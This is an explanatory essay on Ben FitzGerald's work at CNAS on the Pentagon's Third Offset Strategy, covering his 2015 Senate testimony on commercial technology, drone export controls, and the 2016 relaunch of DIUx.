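# Ben FitzGerald on the Third Offset Strategy and the Pentagon's adoption of autonomy and AI

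## FitzGerald, the Third Offset Strategy and the place of AI in it

The Third Offset Strategy was an effort by the US Department of Defense to keep its military lead over China and Russia through new technology, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, and new ways of fighting. Autonomy here means a machine's ability to carry out a task without step-by-step human control. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort in November 2014. His deputy, Robert Work, was its main sponsor until he left office in July 2017.

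Ben FitzGerald followed the strategy from outside government, at a Washington think tank called the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where he ran the program on technology and national security. He came to argue that the Pentagon could find new technology well enough but struggled to mature it, fit it into its forces and gain a military advantage from it. He made that case in Senate testimony in December 2015, in a 2016 assessment of DIUx, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, and in the report "Future Foundry" at the end of that year. He wrote about military technology in general, and AI and autonomy were among several technologies he covered.

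### FitzGerald's career and interests

FitzGerald is Australian and came to defense policy from business. According to CNAS's biographical page, *Ben FitzGerald*, he worked for technology companies including IBM and Unisys, then set up the North American arm of Noetic, a strategy consultancy. He was interested early on in how the Pentagon buys things. His CNAS publications, as listed on the Lowy Institute's *Ben FitzGerald* page, include "Process Over Platforms", on how advanced manufacturing could change defense purchasing.

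After CNAS he joined the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the yearly defense policy bill. From 2018 to 2019 he worked in the Pentagon's acquisition office, where he led the reorganization of the department's old purchasing and technology bureaucracy. In 2019 he became an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which sells software to the military, and at the start of 2024 became its chief executive. Reporting on the appointment in December 2023, Colin Demarest described the company's product Nova as a tool that imitates cyberattacks to expose weak points in a customer's defenses.

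It is unclear whether FitzGerald still runs Rebellion Defense in late 2026. The company's archived biography, *Ben FitzGerald*, lists him as chief executive and as a partner at the investment firm Lupa Systems, while his CNAS page lists only the Lupa post. Neither page is dated.

Either way, at least two years after the last of the work examined here, he acquired a financial interest in the Pentagon buying more software from young companies. His connection with Work matters more for the period covered here. Work had been chief executive of CNAS for about a year before he returned to the Pentagon in May 2014.

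### The first two offsets and the third

In Pentagon usage, an offset is a way of making up for an opponent's strength without matching it tank for tank. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to the 1950s in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's history office. The Soviet Union then had nearly three times the conventional ground forces of the United States and its key allies in Western Europe. President Eisenhower thought matching them would cripple the American economy, so he relied on nuclear weapons instead.

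By the 1970s the Soviet nuclear arsenal rivaled the American one, and the threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons had become much less credible. The Pentagon turned to precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft, and networks linking sensors to firing units, so that a smaller army could destroy the waves of Soviet reinforcements behind the front. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) told a CNAS audience that a 1977 demonstration of the technology, Assault Breaker, badly shook the Soviet military. Within five years, he said, the head of its General Staff had concluded that such weapons could serve the same purpose as tactical nuclear ones.

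Work said of the two earlier offsets, "We know it works," but the Warsaw Pact never invaded Western Europe, so no war tested whether either would have held. As Gentile and colleagues point out, nobody in the Eisenhower administration spoke of a First Offset, and the numbering came mostly from advocates of the third. The story of two successful offsets helped win people over inside the Pentagon, but it was not evidence that a third attempt would succeed.

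By the time of the third offset, China and Russia had precision weapons of their own. Their long-range missiles and air defenses could make it very dangerous for American forces to enter a region or operate inside it, which planners call anti-access/area denial. Work responded with the hypothesis that progress in AI and autonomy would open "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming", as Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reported.

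He also conceded that the United States should not count on a lasting advantage from AI, because commercial firms were driving it and everyone would be able to get it. The earlier offsets had not had this weakness. Work compared the situation to the years between the world wars, when all the major armies had access to radios, aircraft and tanks, and the advantage went to whoever first combined them into working units. If that comparison is right, the strategy's success depended on how fast the Pentagon could adopt technology that its rivals could also buy.

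### Work's five building blocks

AI did not have this central place from the first day. The technologies that Hagel named in his November 2014 speech were robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing. Gentile and colleagues found that the leaders of the effort held contradictory views on which technologies it was about, and that some did not much mind so long as new equipment came with new ways of using it. A study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, did much to shape Work's own view. By December 2015 he had five building blocks to present:

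- Autonomous deep-learning systems, which learn from data and can warn or react faster than people. Work's example of the speed was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where an incoming rocket will land and does not fire if it will hit empty ground.
- Human-machine collaboration, in which a computer helps a person decide. The helmet of the F-35 fighter shows the pilot a single picture that computers have assembled from all around the aircraft.
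- Assisted human operations, meaning devices that help a person do a job. Work compared them to the warning that sounds when a car drifts out of its lane. For soldiers he had in mind wearable electronics and perhaps exoskeletons.
- Human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed systems fight together, as the Army's Apache helicopter does with the Gray Eagle drone.
- Network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons, which can keep working under jamming and cyberattack. The Pentagon was modifying one existing weapon, the Small Diameter Bomb, to operate without GPS.

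Work described how the pieces might work together in a naval battle. Seven missiles fly at a group of enemy ships, and one of them climbs to watch how the ships defend themselves. It sends back anything unfamiliar to a learning machine, which proposes a change of tactics. A human commander then adjusts the software of the next seven missiles. Work said that many people in the Pentagon doubted whether anyone could build and protect such a network. He said that only humans should decide to use lethal force, but he wanted a machine that could defend them against attacks at machine speed.

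His examples included a good deal of ordinary automation along with AI in the stricter sense. Several were already in service in 2015, and a bomb that steers without GPS does not need machine learning. The funding request was also modest. Sadler (2016), in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, put it at $18 billion over five years, including $3 billion for teams of people and machines. The 2017 portion of the $18 billion was $3.6 billion, less than 1 percent of that year's defense budget.

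### How the Pentagon buys equipment

Anything the Third Offset produced would have to pass through the acquisition system, meaning the rules, offices and contracts the Pentagon uses to specify, develop, test and buy equipment. The process normally follows a fixed order, starting when a military service writes a requirement, a formal statement of what the new equipment must do. A program office then invites companies to compete, and the winner spends years on design and prototypes while government testers check the results against the requirement. Large-scale production follows, and Congress has to provide money along the way. This sequence makes some sense for a ship or a fighter aircraft, which the military will use for decades. Even then it can go badly, and according to Sadler, the F-35 was seven years behind schedule and $163 billion over budget. The sequence is awkward for software,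 because the product may change several times before testing is finished.

### Beyond Offset and the question of talking points

FitzGerald's part in the debate began with a CNAS project he directed with Shawn Brimley, the center's director of studies. According to CNAS's *Beyond Offset* page, the project aimed to build a community that would examine the difficulties of defense technology strategy and propose solutions to the Pentagon and industry. The project had close ties to both. One of its two chairs, William Lynn, was a former deputy secretary of defense who was now running the American arm of the defense manufacturer Finmeccanica. Brimley had written a CNAS report on robotic warfare with Work in January 2014, and Gentile and colleagues treat its closing pages almost as a summary of the Third Offset.

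Two days after Hagel's speech, the project's directors welcomed the initiative in *Press Note*, where they also disclosed that Work had run CNAS (FitzGerald and Brimley 2014). They took the speech as proof that the Pentagon was serious and that Work was in charge. But the details were still missing, and they were unsure whether the effort would be "a serious driver of change or merely fodder for talking points". They added that even if the Pentagon sorted out its own problems, it would still need the support of Congress. Their doubts were about execution, and they did not question whether autonomy or robotics was the right bet.

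The project's first working group, which met later that month, raised the same doubt. Sander (2014), in *Exploring a New Offset Strategy*, reported a clear consensus that the Pentagon could not carry out a new offset under its existing bureaucratic processes, and that better processes should come before better weapons. Participants also warned that a strategy that tried to solve every military problem would become a catch phrase, as earlier Pentagon reform movements had. FitzGerald later made a similar argument under his own name, but the session was off the record, and Alexandra Sander, who worked in his program, did not say who had held which opinion.

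In a second session, participants had to say which "baskets of technologies" the military would need to keep its advantage until 2030. Sander's *Third Offset Tech* (2015), published that May, lists autonomy and robotics alongside intelligence analysis, communications, cyber capabilities, and the ability to make and deploy equipment quickly. Participants wanted both armed and unarmed uncrewed systems in the air, on land and at sea. The unarmed ones would mainly spread sensors over a wide area. Suggestions for the armed ones ranged from swarms that deliver weapons to ground robots that would supplement or replace infantry.

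Most participants thought such machines would be mainly useful for watching and striking from a distance in places that an enemy's missiles made too dangerous for American forces. Sander called autonomy and robotics "ethically and technologically complicated" fields and expected the work to take a long time. The group seldom reached consensus. FitzGerald and Brimley led the discussion, but the participants' views cannot be taken as FitzGerald's.

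### FitzGerald on autonomous weapons

A panel discussion from February 2014, nine months before Hagel's speech, is a better source for FitzGerald's own views. In the transcript, Carnegie Council's *The Future of American Warfighting* (2014), he calls the public debate about "killer robots" confused. The drones of the time were aircraft with remote pilots. He argued that they were contentious because of the policy of using them against irregular fighters, often outside war zones and at a risk to civilians. Few people objected when the same kind of aircraft hit tanks in Libya.

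FitzGerald thought it would be rare and good to debate autonomy before the weapons arrived. He asked whether the human should be at the trigger or at the point where someone develops the target, or whether it is enough for the human to be "represented in the code", but he gave no answer. He predicted that operational need would push the military toward autonomy, for example if the Air Force found itself unable to control the air somewhere or another country started using autonomous systems in large numbers. Left to themselves, he said, the armed services would keep autonomy as a side project, and autonomous programs were already taking more than their share of budget cuts.

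Cost was part of his reasoning. An F-22 fighter cost $187 million, he said, and an opponent could send up 200 simple drones at $1,000 each, about a thousandth of the price in total. The figures are only an illustration, since a drone at that price could hardly have caught an F-22 in flight, but they show why he expected other countries to force a decision.

He ended his opening remarks by complaining that the Pentagon spends billions on hardware but neglects the much cheaper work of developing values and concepts of operations (plans for how forces will use a piece of equipment in combat). He compared it to a film studio that keeps buying special effects when it needs a better script. This complaint is more relevant to his later work than the drones are. He also called ethics the challenge of the time on this issue.

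These were questions about accountability, policy and cost. Neither the press note nor CNAS's short summary of its December 2014 video with him, *Beyond Offset Working Group Interview*, contains anything on the separate danger that an AI system might behave in ways its makers did not intend.

### The end of the label

The Third Offset survived as a named strategy for about a year after Work left office. James Mattis, who became defense secretary in January 2017, saw it as a way to get new capabilities rather than a strategy. According to Gentile and colleagues, he kept some of the ideas and dropped the name. Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the effort's steering panel only once, for a briefing on Project Maven and the case for making AI a focus. The panel last met in June or July 2018.

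The 2018 National Defense Strategy put competition between states ahead of terrorism and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. Gentile and colleagues count this as a success for Work. They relied heavily on interviews with participants, who had some reason to see their own influence in the strategy, and they accept that nobody can prove a direct link. They are more definite that the Third Offset, during its short life, did not produce a set of capabilities that offset those of China and Russia.

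## The 2015 Senate testimony: why commercial technology was hard for the Pentagon to use

On December 1, 2015, FitzGerald testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee about why the Pentagon had trouble using commercial technology. Such technology is developed for civilian markets, mostly with private money, and is available to any buyer. A week earlier, President Obama had signed a defense policy bill that made it easier for the Pentagon to buy commercial technology, and the committee's chairman, John McCain, wanted to know what to do next. The other witnesses were Jacques Gansler, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Dan Ward, a retired Air Force acquisition officer. FitzGerald spoke as a researcher and as the former head of a small firm that had worked mostly for the Pentagon.

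### From main customer to one of many

In his written statement, *Acquisition Reform* (2015), FitzGerald looked at how well the needs of American strategy, the available technology and the way companies did business fitted together. He thought they fitted well in the 1970s and 1980s, the years of the second offset. The United States had one main enemy, and the Pentagon was by far the biggest funder of microprocessors, computer networking, data compression and GPS. This gave it privileged access to them, which export controls protected. The Pentagon's spending also helped create a civilian industry, and FitzGerald said Intel, Cisco and Apple would not exist without that spending.

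By 2015 the threats ranged from major powers to terrorist groups, and no single capability would work against all of them. There were also many more technologies to choose from. FitzGerald listed "artificial intelligence and automation", big data, 3D printing, hypersonic weapons and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. His statement does not mention AI anywhere else, and its argument does not depend on it. But the Pentagon had barely changed how it bought technology. It still went through the same long sequence from requirement to production and then restricted exports, and it followed similar principles for an aircraft carrier and a very small drone.

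He gave two sets of figures to show how the Pentagon's position in the market had changed. Apple had $203 billion in cash, equal to the combined value he gave for Lockheed Martin ($70 billion), General Dynamics ($45 billion), Raytheon ($38 billion), Northrop Grumman ($34 billion) and BAE Systems ($16 billion). The Pentagon's research and development budget was about $60 billion, while worldwide spending was more than $1 trillion.

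The Apple comparison shows only that a large technology company could do without defense contracts. The comparison with worldwide research spending is more useful, although the worldwide total includes fields such as medicine, so the Pentagon's share of the research it cared about was probably higher than 6 percent. FitzGerald pointed out that the Pentagon's research budget was larger in constant dollars than in the early 1970s. Research spending elsewhere had grown faster. Gansler blamed cuts in research funding and wanted Congress to reverse them. On FitzGerald's figures, that would not have restored the Pentagon's earlier share, since even a doubled budget would have been little more than a tenth of the world total.

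In the hearing record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform* (2016), FitzGerald says that the second offset in the 1970s was itself a case of William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, "managing around the system". So the acquisition system may not have worked well even when the Pentagon dominated the market. The bigger change since then was that the Pentagon lost that dominance, which had given companies a reason to put up with a slow and awkward buyer.

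### Four uses of commercial technology

FitzGerald still thought the military needed commercial technology, and he described four ways of using it. He took the description almost word for word from *Time for a Private-Sector Pivot on Military Technology* (2015), an article he had published that May with Katrina Timlin, an analyst at the consulting firm Avascent.

- Buying ordinary products as they are. The Pentagon already did this with smartphones and email. FitzGerald and Timlin suggested using commercial drones for some battlefield tasks, at a fraction of the cost of military models. The savings could go to things no civilian market would produce, such as a stealthy armed drone.
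- Putting commercial parts into military systems. This is easier when the system is modular, so that engineers can replace one part without redesigning the rest. The F-22 fighter was the warning, because advances in computing had left its processor behind.
- Building military equipment entirely from commercial parts. The Air Force had made a supercomputer out of PlayStation 3 game consoles. Ward gave the details at the hearing: it took 1,760 consoles, cost less than a tenth as much as a comparable machine, and was the fastest supercomputer in the department when it was delivered in 2010.
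- Combining commercial products with military systems. The Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, had written software for Android tablets that let troops on the ground coordinate air support with aircrews.

Gansler illustrated the savings from commercial parts with the JDAM, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. An independent estimate put the kit's cost at $69,000 with parts built to military specifications, but the Pentagon paid $18,000 for the version with commercial parts.

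Buying commercial products can clearly save a lot of money, but McCain noted that the Air Force had spent over $1 billion trying to install a commercial logistics system and got nothing usable. When FitzGerald argued for modular design, McCain replied that it had been "disastrous" for the mine-hunting equipment on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship designed to carry interchangeable modules.

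### What kept companies away

Many young companies could raise money from investors and sell to civilians, so they had little reason to put up with the difficulty of selling to the Pentagon. FitzGerald said that a sale could take years and that the contract might then run for decades; some engineers had spent their whole careers on the F-22. Requirements and tests meant to reduce risk could change a product so much that no civilian customer would want it. Companies also faced special accounting rules, frequent audits, and contracts that fixed prices and even profit margins.

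He also named intellectual property as an area for reform but did not explain the problem. McCain explained it in his opening remarks, saying the new law would keep companies from having to give up intellectual property they had developed at their own expense. A software company that had to give up its intellectual property could lose its main asset.

The most specific evidence came from FitzGerald's own consulting business. Many of his contracts covered his costs and added a fixed fee, leaving a profit of about 7 percent. He could spend more but not earn more, which gave him an incentive to spend on things like nice office furniture. Continuing resolutions, the stopgap budgets Congress passes when it has not agreed on a full one, twice almost put him out of business. Pentagon customers wanted to hire him but could not start new work, and he had to hold cash he would rather have invested.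 A company selling robots or software might have had different problems. Congress was also responsible for the stopgap budgets, so reform inside the Pentagon would not have ended them.

The volume of rules is harder to judge. Gansler's figure of 180,000 pages was for the whole Code of Federal Regulations, which covers every federal agency, though Defense News (2015) reported it as the amount of regulation on the acquisition system. Ward, who had read much of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, told the senators that ignorance of it held up innovation more than the rules themselves did. Many of its clauses encourage speed and simplicity. FitzGerald was also unsure that the Pentagon would use the legal powers it already had.

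FitzGerald's example from robotics was Boston Dynamics, which he called DARPA's leading robotics provider. Google had acquired the company, along with much of the driverless-car technology that came out of DARPA's Grand Challenge, a competition for robotic vehicles. He said that both had found "a more welcoming and sustainable home" at Google and that the Pentagon had lost the chance to benefit fully from its own early investment.

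FitzGerald did not show that the Pentagon had tried to buy these machines from Google and failed. He counted it as a success when Pentagon money helped build Intel and Apple. According to him, the difference is that the Pentagon could use the results in the 1970s.

FitzGerald told Senator Jeanne Shaheen that the Pentagon had many ways to fund a new idea but then had trouble bringing the result into its regular programs. If it failed, it had paid for something it would never use, or for a commercial product that its adversaries could buy. He said In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed investment fund that Augustine had helped to set up, had the same limit. It was excellent for getting prototypes and bringing in new companies, but nobody had a good model for getting from there to a large military program.

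FitzGerald thought companies had reasons to work with the Pentagon, which could offer them hard problems, test ranges, and money for immature technology without taking a share of the business. But they would invest their own time and capital only if they could also sell the result to civilians, so he turned next to export controls.

### The drone-export case

When Senator Mike Rounds asked the witnesses for one or two priorities, FitzGerald began with export controls and said that Congress should "blow the current system up and start again". He gave the example of Jordan, to which the United States sold F-16 fighters but would not sell armed Predator drones because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987 that now has 35 members. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) explains that the regime is meant to limit the spread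 of missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction, but also covers drones. It sets a "strong presumption" against exporting any that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers.

China was trying to sell Jordan its own drones instead. FitzGerald argued that the American refusal to sell no longer kept anyone from getting the technology. It cost American companies business, gave China a foothold with an American ally, and would leave the United States with less influence over how Jordan used its drones.

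He added that Israel had supplied over 60 percent of the world's drones since 1985 and the United States only 24 percent. The article he cited was about exports, so these figures leave out drones that countries built for their own forces. He also thought the policy was making American companies less competitive technologically, and pointed out that the Indian Army had just turned down the American Raven as insufficiently "futuristic". But the Raven, a drone for foot soldiers, is far too small for the missile rules to matter, and the United States had offered it to India. Jordan is a much better example, but even there FitzGerald did not consider whether looser American rules on drones might lead other countries to loosen theirs on missiles.

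American policy has since moved a long way in his direction. In July 2020 the State Department's spokesperson, Morgan Ortagus, announced in *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* (2020) that the government would treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometers per hour as part of a less restricted category. The Predator is slow enough to qualify, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The Biden administration made further changes. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews those of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) used the F-16 as its example, as FitzGerald had ten years earlier, and reported that the change allowed the sale of more than 100 Reaper drones to Saudi Arabia. The United States still belongs to the missile regime and has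 only changed how it interprets the rules.

The easing continued in January 2026, when the Commerce Department simplified its controls on drone sales to trusted allies, according to *白宫：美国拟简化对盟国的武器出口* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The report also describes a new White House industrial strategy that calls for simpler arms-export controls in general.

Israel no longer dominates the trade. The United States and Iran account for 86 percent of military drone exports, according to data from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). The main reason seems to be the war in Ukraine. The looser rules cannot explain much of this change, because they apply to large drones, and Kuramitsu noted that as late as September 2025 the United States was not supplying those to Ukraine.

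The United States now also imports drones. In February 2026 a Ukrainian model came sixth out of 25 in a Pentagon trial and won an order for 2,000, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Україна вперше офіційно дозволила експорт бойових дронів для армії США* (2026). Ukraine had approved the export by early July. This purchase moved much faster than the purchasing FitzGerald described. Taiwan may be another supplier, and one analyst quoted in Military Times' *The US usually sells weapons to Taiwan* (2026) thought Taiwan's biggest attraction was a supply chain that excludes China.

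### Technology that anyone can buy

FitzGerald raised the main objection to his own argument. Commercial technology is widely available, he wrote, and "therefore cannot provide the U.S. with unique military advantage". The Pentagon had to improve its purchasing and also use the technology in ways that other countries could not.

In the testimony, he proposed integration, combining commercial and military technology into something more useful than either. Anyone can buy an Android tablet, but they cannot use it to call in a precision strike over a secure network. The example is convincing, but the advantage comes from the military network and armed aircraft, which the tablet makes cheaper and easier to use. A rival with its own aircraft and network could use tablets in the same way.

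One suggestion in FitzGerald's article with Timlin was to compete in fields such as propulsion and directed energy, where the engineering and the cost keep products off the mass market for some time. This is probably the strongest answer to the objection, but it also accepts it, since the Pentagon would again rely on technology it develops itself. FitzGerald and Timlin also counted on American officers, whose training they thought made them good at finding new uses for equipment. They may have been right, but they did not compare American officers with Chinese or Russian ones.

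They admitted that none of their proposals would produce a lead lasting decades. "Short-term advantage is better than no advantage at all," they wrote. That is true, but a military that relies on short leads has to keep replacing them, and the complaint was that the Pentagon bought things too slowly. So this part of the answer depended on reforms that had not yet happened.

The Pentagon could move quickly in an emergency, as it did during the Iraq war, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates went around the normal process to get mine-resistant vehicles to the troops. But FitzGerald worried that the crisis needed to force a change was becoming bigger than the crisis the military was trying to respond to. He also complained that the Pentagon shut down its special arrangements once the emergency was over.

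FitzGerald told Senator Rounds that his second priority was to start many more programs, each smaller and shorter, so that the Pentagon would risk less on each and could cancel failures earlier. Augustine, who spoke next, wanted to make programs much harder to start and to change afterward. He pointed to the Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, the Patriot missile and the Abrams tank, which the Army had stuck with since the early 1970s and still used. The two men may have had different products in mind, and FitzGerald said that the Pentagon should not buy everything the same way.

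After the hearing, Senator Jack Reed asked which technologies the Pentagon should develop jointly with companies and which it should buy off the shelf. FitzGerald had not answered when the record went to print.

### The same complaint in 2025

The Senate Armed Services Committee returned to the subject on January 28, 2025, at a hearing published as *Defense Innovation and Acquisition Reform* (2026). One witness, James Geurts, had run acquisition for the Navy and for Special Operations Command. In his prepared statement for the *Hearing on Defense Innovation and Acquisition Reform* (2025), he blamed decades of accumulated rules, a culture afraid of risk, and so many overlapping offices that it was unclear who was responsible for anything. He wrote that piecemeal changes would not be enough.

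Senator Tim Sheehy, who had founded a defense company, put it more bluntly: "I don't think we really have an innovation problem." He thought companies and military laboratories were inventing plenty, and the hard part was adopting their inventions and getting them to the troops. Geurts agreed. He said program managers had to ask dozens of people before moving a dollar to a better use, and might spend years setting up a program to adopt a new technology. He wanted to give them more authority and hold them accountable for the results.

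Much of this resembles what was said at the 2015 hearing. Geurts said that the Pentagon had "lots of great authorities" but had not fully used them or trained its staff to do so, as FitzGerald had feared. He also called stopgap budgets very damaging. But he said that commercial companies and the government had begun to trust each other over the previous five years, and that the task now was to make their successes routine.

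The agreement between the two hearings is useful but limited evidence. Sheehy had been in the business, and Shyam Sankar, another witness who said the same thing, was the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon. Geurts had also moved to the private sector, but he is a more persuasive witness because he had run the purchasing himself for years. Reed, who had attended both hearings, warned that many of the rules existed because the Pentagon had failed in the past or contractors had behaved badly. FitzGerald had said very little in 2015 about what the audits and tests might be preventing.

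## DIUx in 2016: what a small outside office could and could not change

Ash Carter, who replaced Hagel as defense secretary in February 2015, tried to solve part of the problem by putting an office near the companies. He announced Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, at Stanford University that April, on the first visit to Silicon Valley by a defense secretary in almost 20 years. The office opened later that year under its first director, George Duchak.

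Army Colonel Kuykendall wrote in an Air War College paper that Carter set up DIUx in support of the Third Offset Strategy. The connection was fairly loose. DIUx looked for any commercial technology with a military use, and Carter did not mention the strategy in his main statement about the office a year later. But DIUx was an early test of whether the Pentagon could adopt commercial technology, which the strategy required.

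### A difficult first year

Carter reported DIUx's first results in May 2016, in a statement the Belfer Center republished as *What's Next for DoD's First Start-Up*. The staff had contacted more than 500 entrepreneurs and firms and lined up funding for nearly two dozen projects, from wind-powered drones to data analysis tools. These figures cover meetings and plans, and Carter did not name a product that troops were already using.

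Part of the trouble was that people disagreed about what DIUx was for. FitzGerald and Schulman (2016) wrote in *DIUx, Silicon Valley, and Innovation at the Pentagon* that people gave different answers, even inside the office: outreach, looking for technology, signing contracts with startups, or bringing "innovation" into the Pentagon in general. The office was also small, and because its launch had been so prominent, it could not fix its early mistakes in private, as a startup can.

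DIUx also had no way to sign contracts quickly at first, according to *A Requiem for Defense Innovation* (Kirchhoff 2023). Christopher Kirchhoff helped run DIUx after its first year, so he had some reason to be hard on the earlier version. Still, an office that introduced companies to the Pentagon but could not soon offer them work was likely to disappoint them.

### The April 2016 memo

On April 28, 2016, FitzGerald and Loren DeJonge Schulman, CNAS's deputy director of studies, assessed Carter's whole innovation agenda in *12 Months In*, a 15-page paper written as a memo to him. Carter had eight months left in office, and the paper proposed steps he could take to make his progress last.

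They thought Carter had done well at reaching people outside Washington, but that new ideas ran into the Pentagon's procedures and habits once they got there. In a passage that Defense News quoted, they wrote that innovation had "hit peak buzzword" at the Pentagon, and that some people suspected that the more the Pentagon talked about innovation, the less it innovated.

FitzGerald told the paper that Carter should now change the incentives of the officials inside the Pentagon who handled technology and purchasing. Senior leaders had praised the Silicon Valley idea of failing fast, but their staff had seen no proof that they could fail without losing their jobs or being called before a congressional hearing. He advised Carter to find something that was going badly, cancel it publicly and reward the people who had tried.

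This advice is sensible, because a cancellation is more convincing than another speech, but it would be hard to follow. Someone would have to distinguish a good attempt that failed from a badly run project, and then defend the reward to Congress, which had paid for both.

FitzGerald also thought Carter had accidentally caused some problems. Carter often used "Silicon Valley" as shorthand for everything outside the Pentagon, so generals flew to California for meetings that produced no results. FitzGerald said this wasted people's time and "burns bridges before they've been built". Established defense companies also got the impression that Carter did not think they innovated.

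### The relaunch and the argument about failure

Carter relaunched DIUx on May 11, 13 days after the memo. He already had a new team to introduce, so the memo can hardly have prompted the relaunch. Raj Shah, an F-16 pilot in the National Guard who had co-founded a technology company, became managing partner. The other partners were Kirchhoff, a former White House official; Isaac Taylor, from Google's research arm; and Vishaal Hariprasad, who had co-founded a cybersecurity company.

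DIUx would now report directly to Carter and open a second office in Boston. Carter also asked Congress for $30 million for DIUx to spend on new companies. That was about 0.04 percent of the nearly $72 billion he requested for all research and development.

Mehta (2016), in *Carter Gambles with DIUx Direct Report*, called the changes a "tacit admission" that the first setup had not worked. FitzGerald and Schulman, in their press note issued on the day of the relaunch, wrote instead that DIUx "should not be viewed as a failure" and that Carter was increasing his commitment. They credited the office with showing that the Pentagon could set up a new organization quickly, and with helping to identify the reforms Carter was making.

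A day later, Defense One published the more bluntly titled *The DIUx Is Dead. Long Live The DIUx* (2016). Defense One lists it under FitzGerald's name, and several of its sentences also appear in the press note he wrote with Schulman. FitzGerald argued that the Pentagon encourages "late" failure because officials whose programs are in trouble have little to gain by saying so. They are safer asking for more money, extending the schedule and bringing in more experts, so the problems grow until a defense secretary has to step in.

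His examples were programs that Robert Gates had ended or restructured as secretary, including the F-22 fighter, a presidential helicopter and a Marine Corps landing vehicle. Gates won praise for being decisive, but few people asked why the decisions had reached his desk. Carter had admitted a problem within a year and corrected it, which FitzGerald considered rarer. FitzGerald thought this example of "early" failure might be Carter's most important legacy in innovation. He wrote that the most acute obstacle was "perverse incentives that drive bad behavior and decisions", rather than a lack of talent, technology, authorities or resources.

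The press note and the article are consistent if only the first version of the office failed, not the idea behind it. FitzGerald probably meant something like this. But this reading weakens the lesson, because an office that has not really failed cannot show officials that failing is safe.

Carter's actions also only partly matched what FitzGerald had recommended in April. He thanked Duchak and gave him another Pentagon job, spreading new practices elsewhere in the department, which was a kind of reward for trying. But he canceled nothing, and the office grew. DIUx was Carter's own project, so he could admit its faults without asking anyone's permission. The manager of a large weapons program answers to a military service, a contractor and several congressional committees, and the relaunch did not change that.

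### Workarounds, Uber and the F-22

FitzGerald gave a speech at CNAS's annual conference in June, a few minutes before Carter was due to speak. FitzGerald (2016), in *Defense Innovation*, said his real subject was why change is so hard in the Defense Department. He now listed DIUx as a workaround, alongside the organization the Pentagon had created to deal with roadside bombs and the special process for buying mine-resistant vehicles.

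He thought workarounds kept appearing because people did not believe the Pentagon could change fundamentally but felt they had to do something. He did not object to them when the military needed quick results. But he repeated a question from Dan Ward, the retired officer who had testified alongside him, about when the workaround could become the actual system.

Pentagon staff also believed they were already innovating. They had so many laboratories, war games, schools and strategy groups that these competed with one another, and a really new idea had to get past the "entrenched innovators". FitzGerald said much of this work was real innovation, but of a kind suited to competition with the Soviet Union. This helps explain why some officials resented being sent to Silicon Valley.

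He illustrated the difference by comparing Uber with the F-22. Uber had written new software, but its main innovation was a business model that used existing cars, smartphones and GPS to connect riders with drivers, and that challenged the usual rules on licensing and employment. The F-22 was an extraordinary piece of engineering, but the Air Force had bought it by decades-old methods and flew it according to familiar concepts of operation. Engineers conceived it late in the Cold War, and it first saw combat over Syria. The Air Force ended up with only 187.

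FitzGerald asked whether the F-22 had improved deterrence, and whether it had been worth the billions compared with what else the Pentagon could have bought. He did not answer, and it would be difficult to, because the Air Force cannot count the wars an aircraft prevented in the way that Uber can see every day whether people want its service. The comparison with Uber is more useful for showing that new technology and new ways of working are separate things, and that the Pentagon was much better at the first.

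FitzGerald had been skeptical of Carter's approach, which was to make small bets and hope that the momentum would outlast him. By June he thought there were so many initiatives that some would probably survive. But they were all "on the edge", and a new administration could easily shut them down. The next secretary would have to work on the core of the Pentagon, including the requirements system, testing, recruitment and the inspector general's office, though none of this work would make the front page.

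He also complained that people in defense reduce complex problems to a single cause, such as leadership, education or authorities, "when really it's all of the above". A month earlier he had singled out incentives himself. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, since the most acute obstacle need not be the only one, but they would lead a new secretary to do different things. If incentives are the main problem, changing how the Pentagon promotes and rewards people should solve most of it. But if the other causes matter as well, an office like DIUx could have willing staff and legal authority and still get stuck for lack of money.

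### DIU's contracts

In the May article, FitzGerald wrote that people should judge DIUx by "practical innovations applied to real DOD problems in collaboration with new partners". The relaunched office soon had a better way of producing them. In 2016 it developed a procedure called a commercial solutions opening, which works in stages:

- The staff publish a broad description of a military problem, without a detailed requirement.
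- Companies reply with a short paper or a few slides, usually no more than five pages or 15 slides.
- The staff invite some of them to pitch, then negotiate an agreement for a prototype. It falls outside most federal purchasing rules.
- If the prototype works, the Pentagon can order production without holding another competition.

Congress had already provided the legal authority, but according to Kirchhoff, nobody in the department had bothered to use it. This supports FitzGerald's claim that the department did not lack authorities.

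Kirchhoff wrote that DIUx could close such an agreement in under a month, but most took much longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) that DIU aimed to make awards in 60 to 90 days, but 85 percent of those from 2016 to 2023 took more than 90. The average was about 172 days, which is still quick compared with the years that FitzGerald said a sale to the Pentagon could take.

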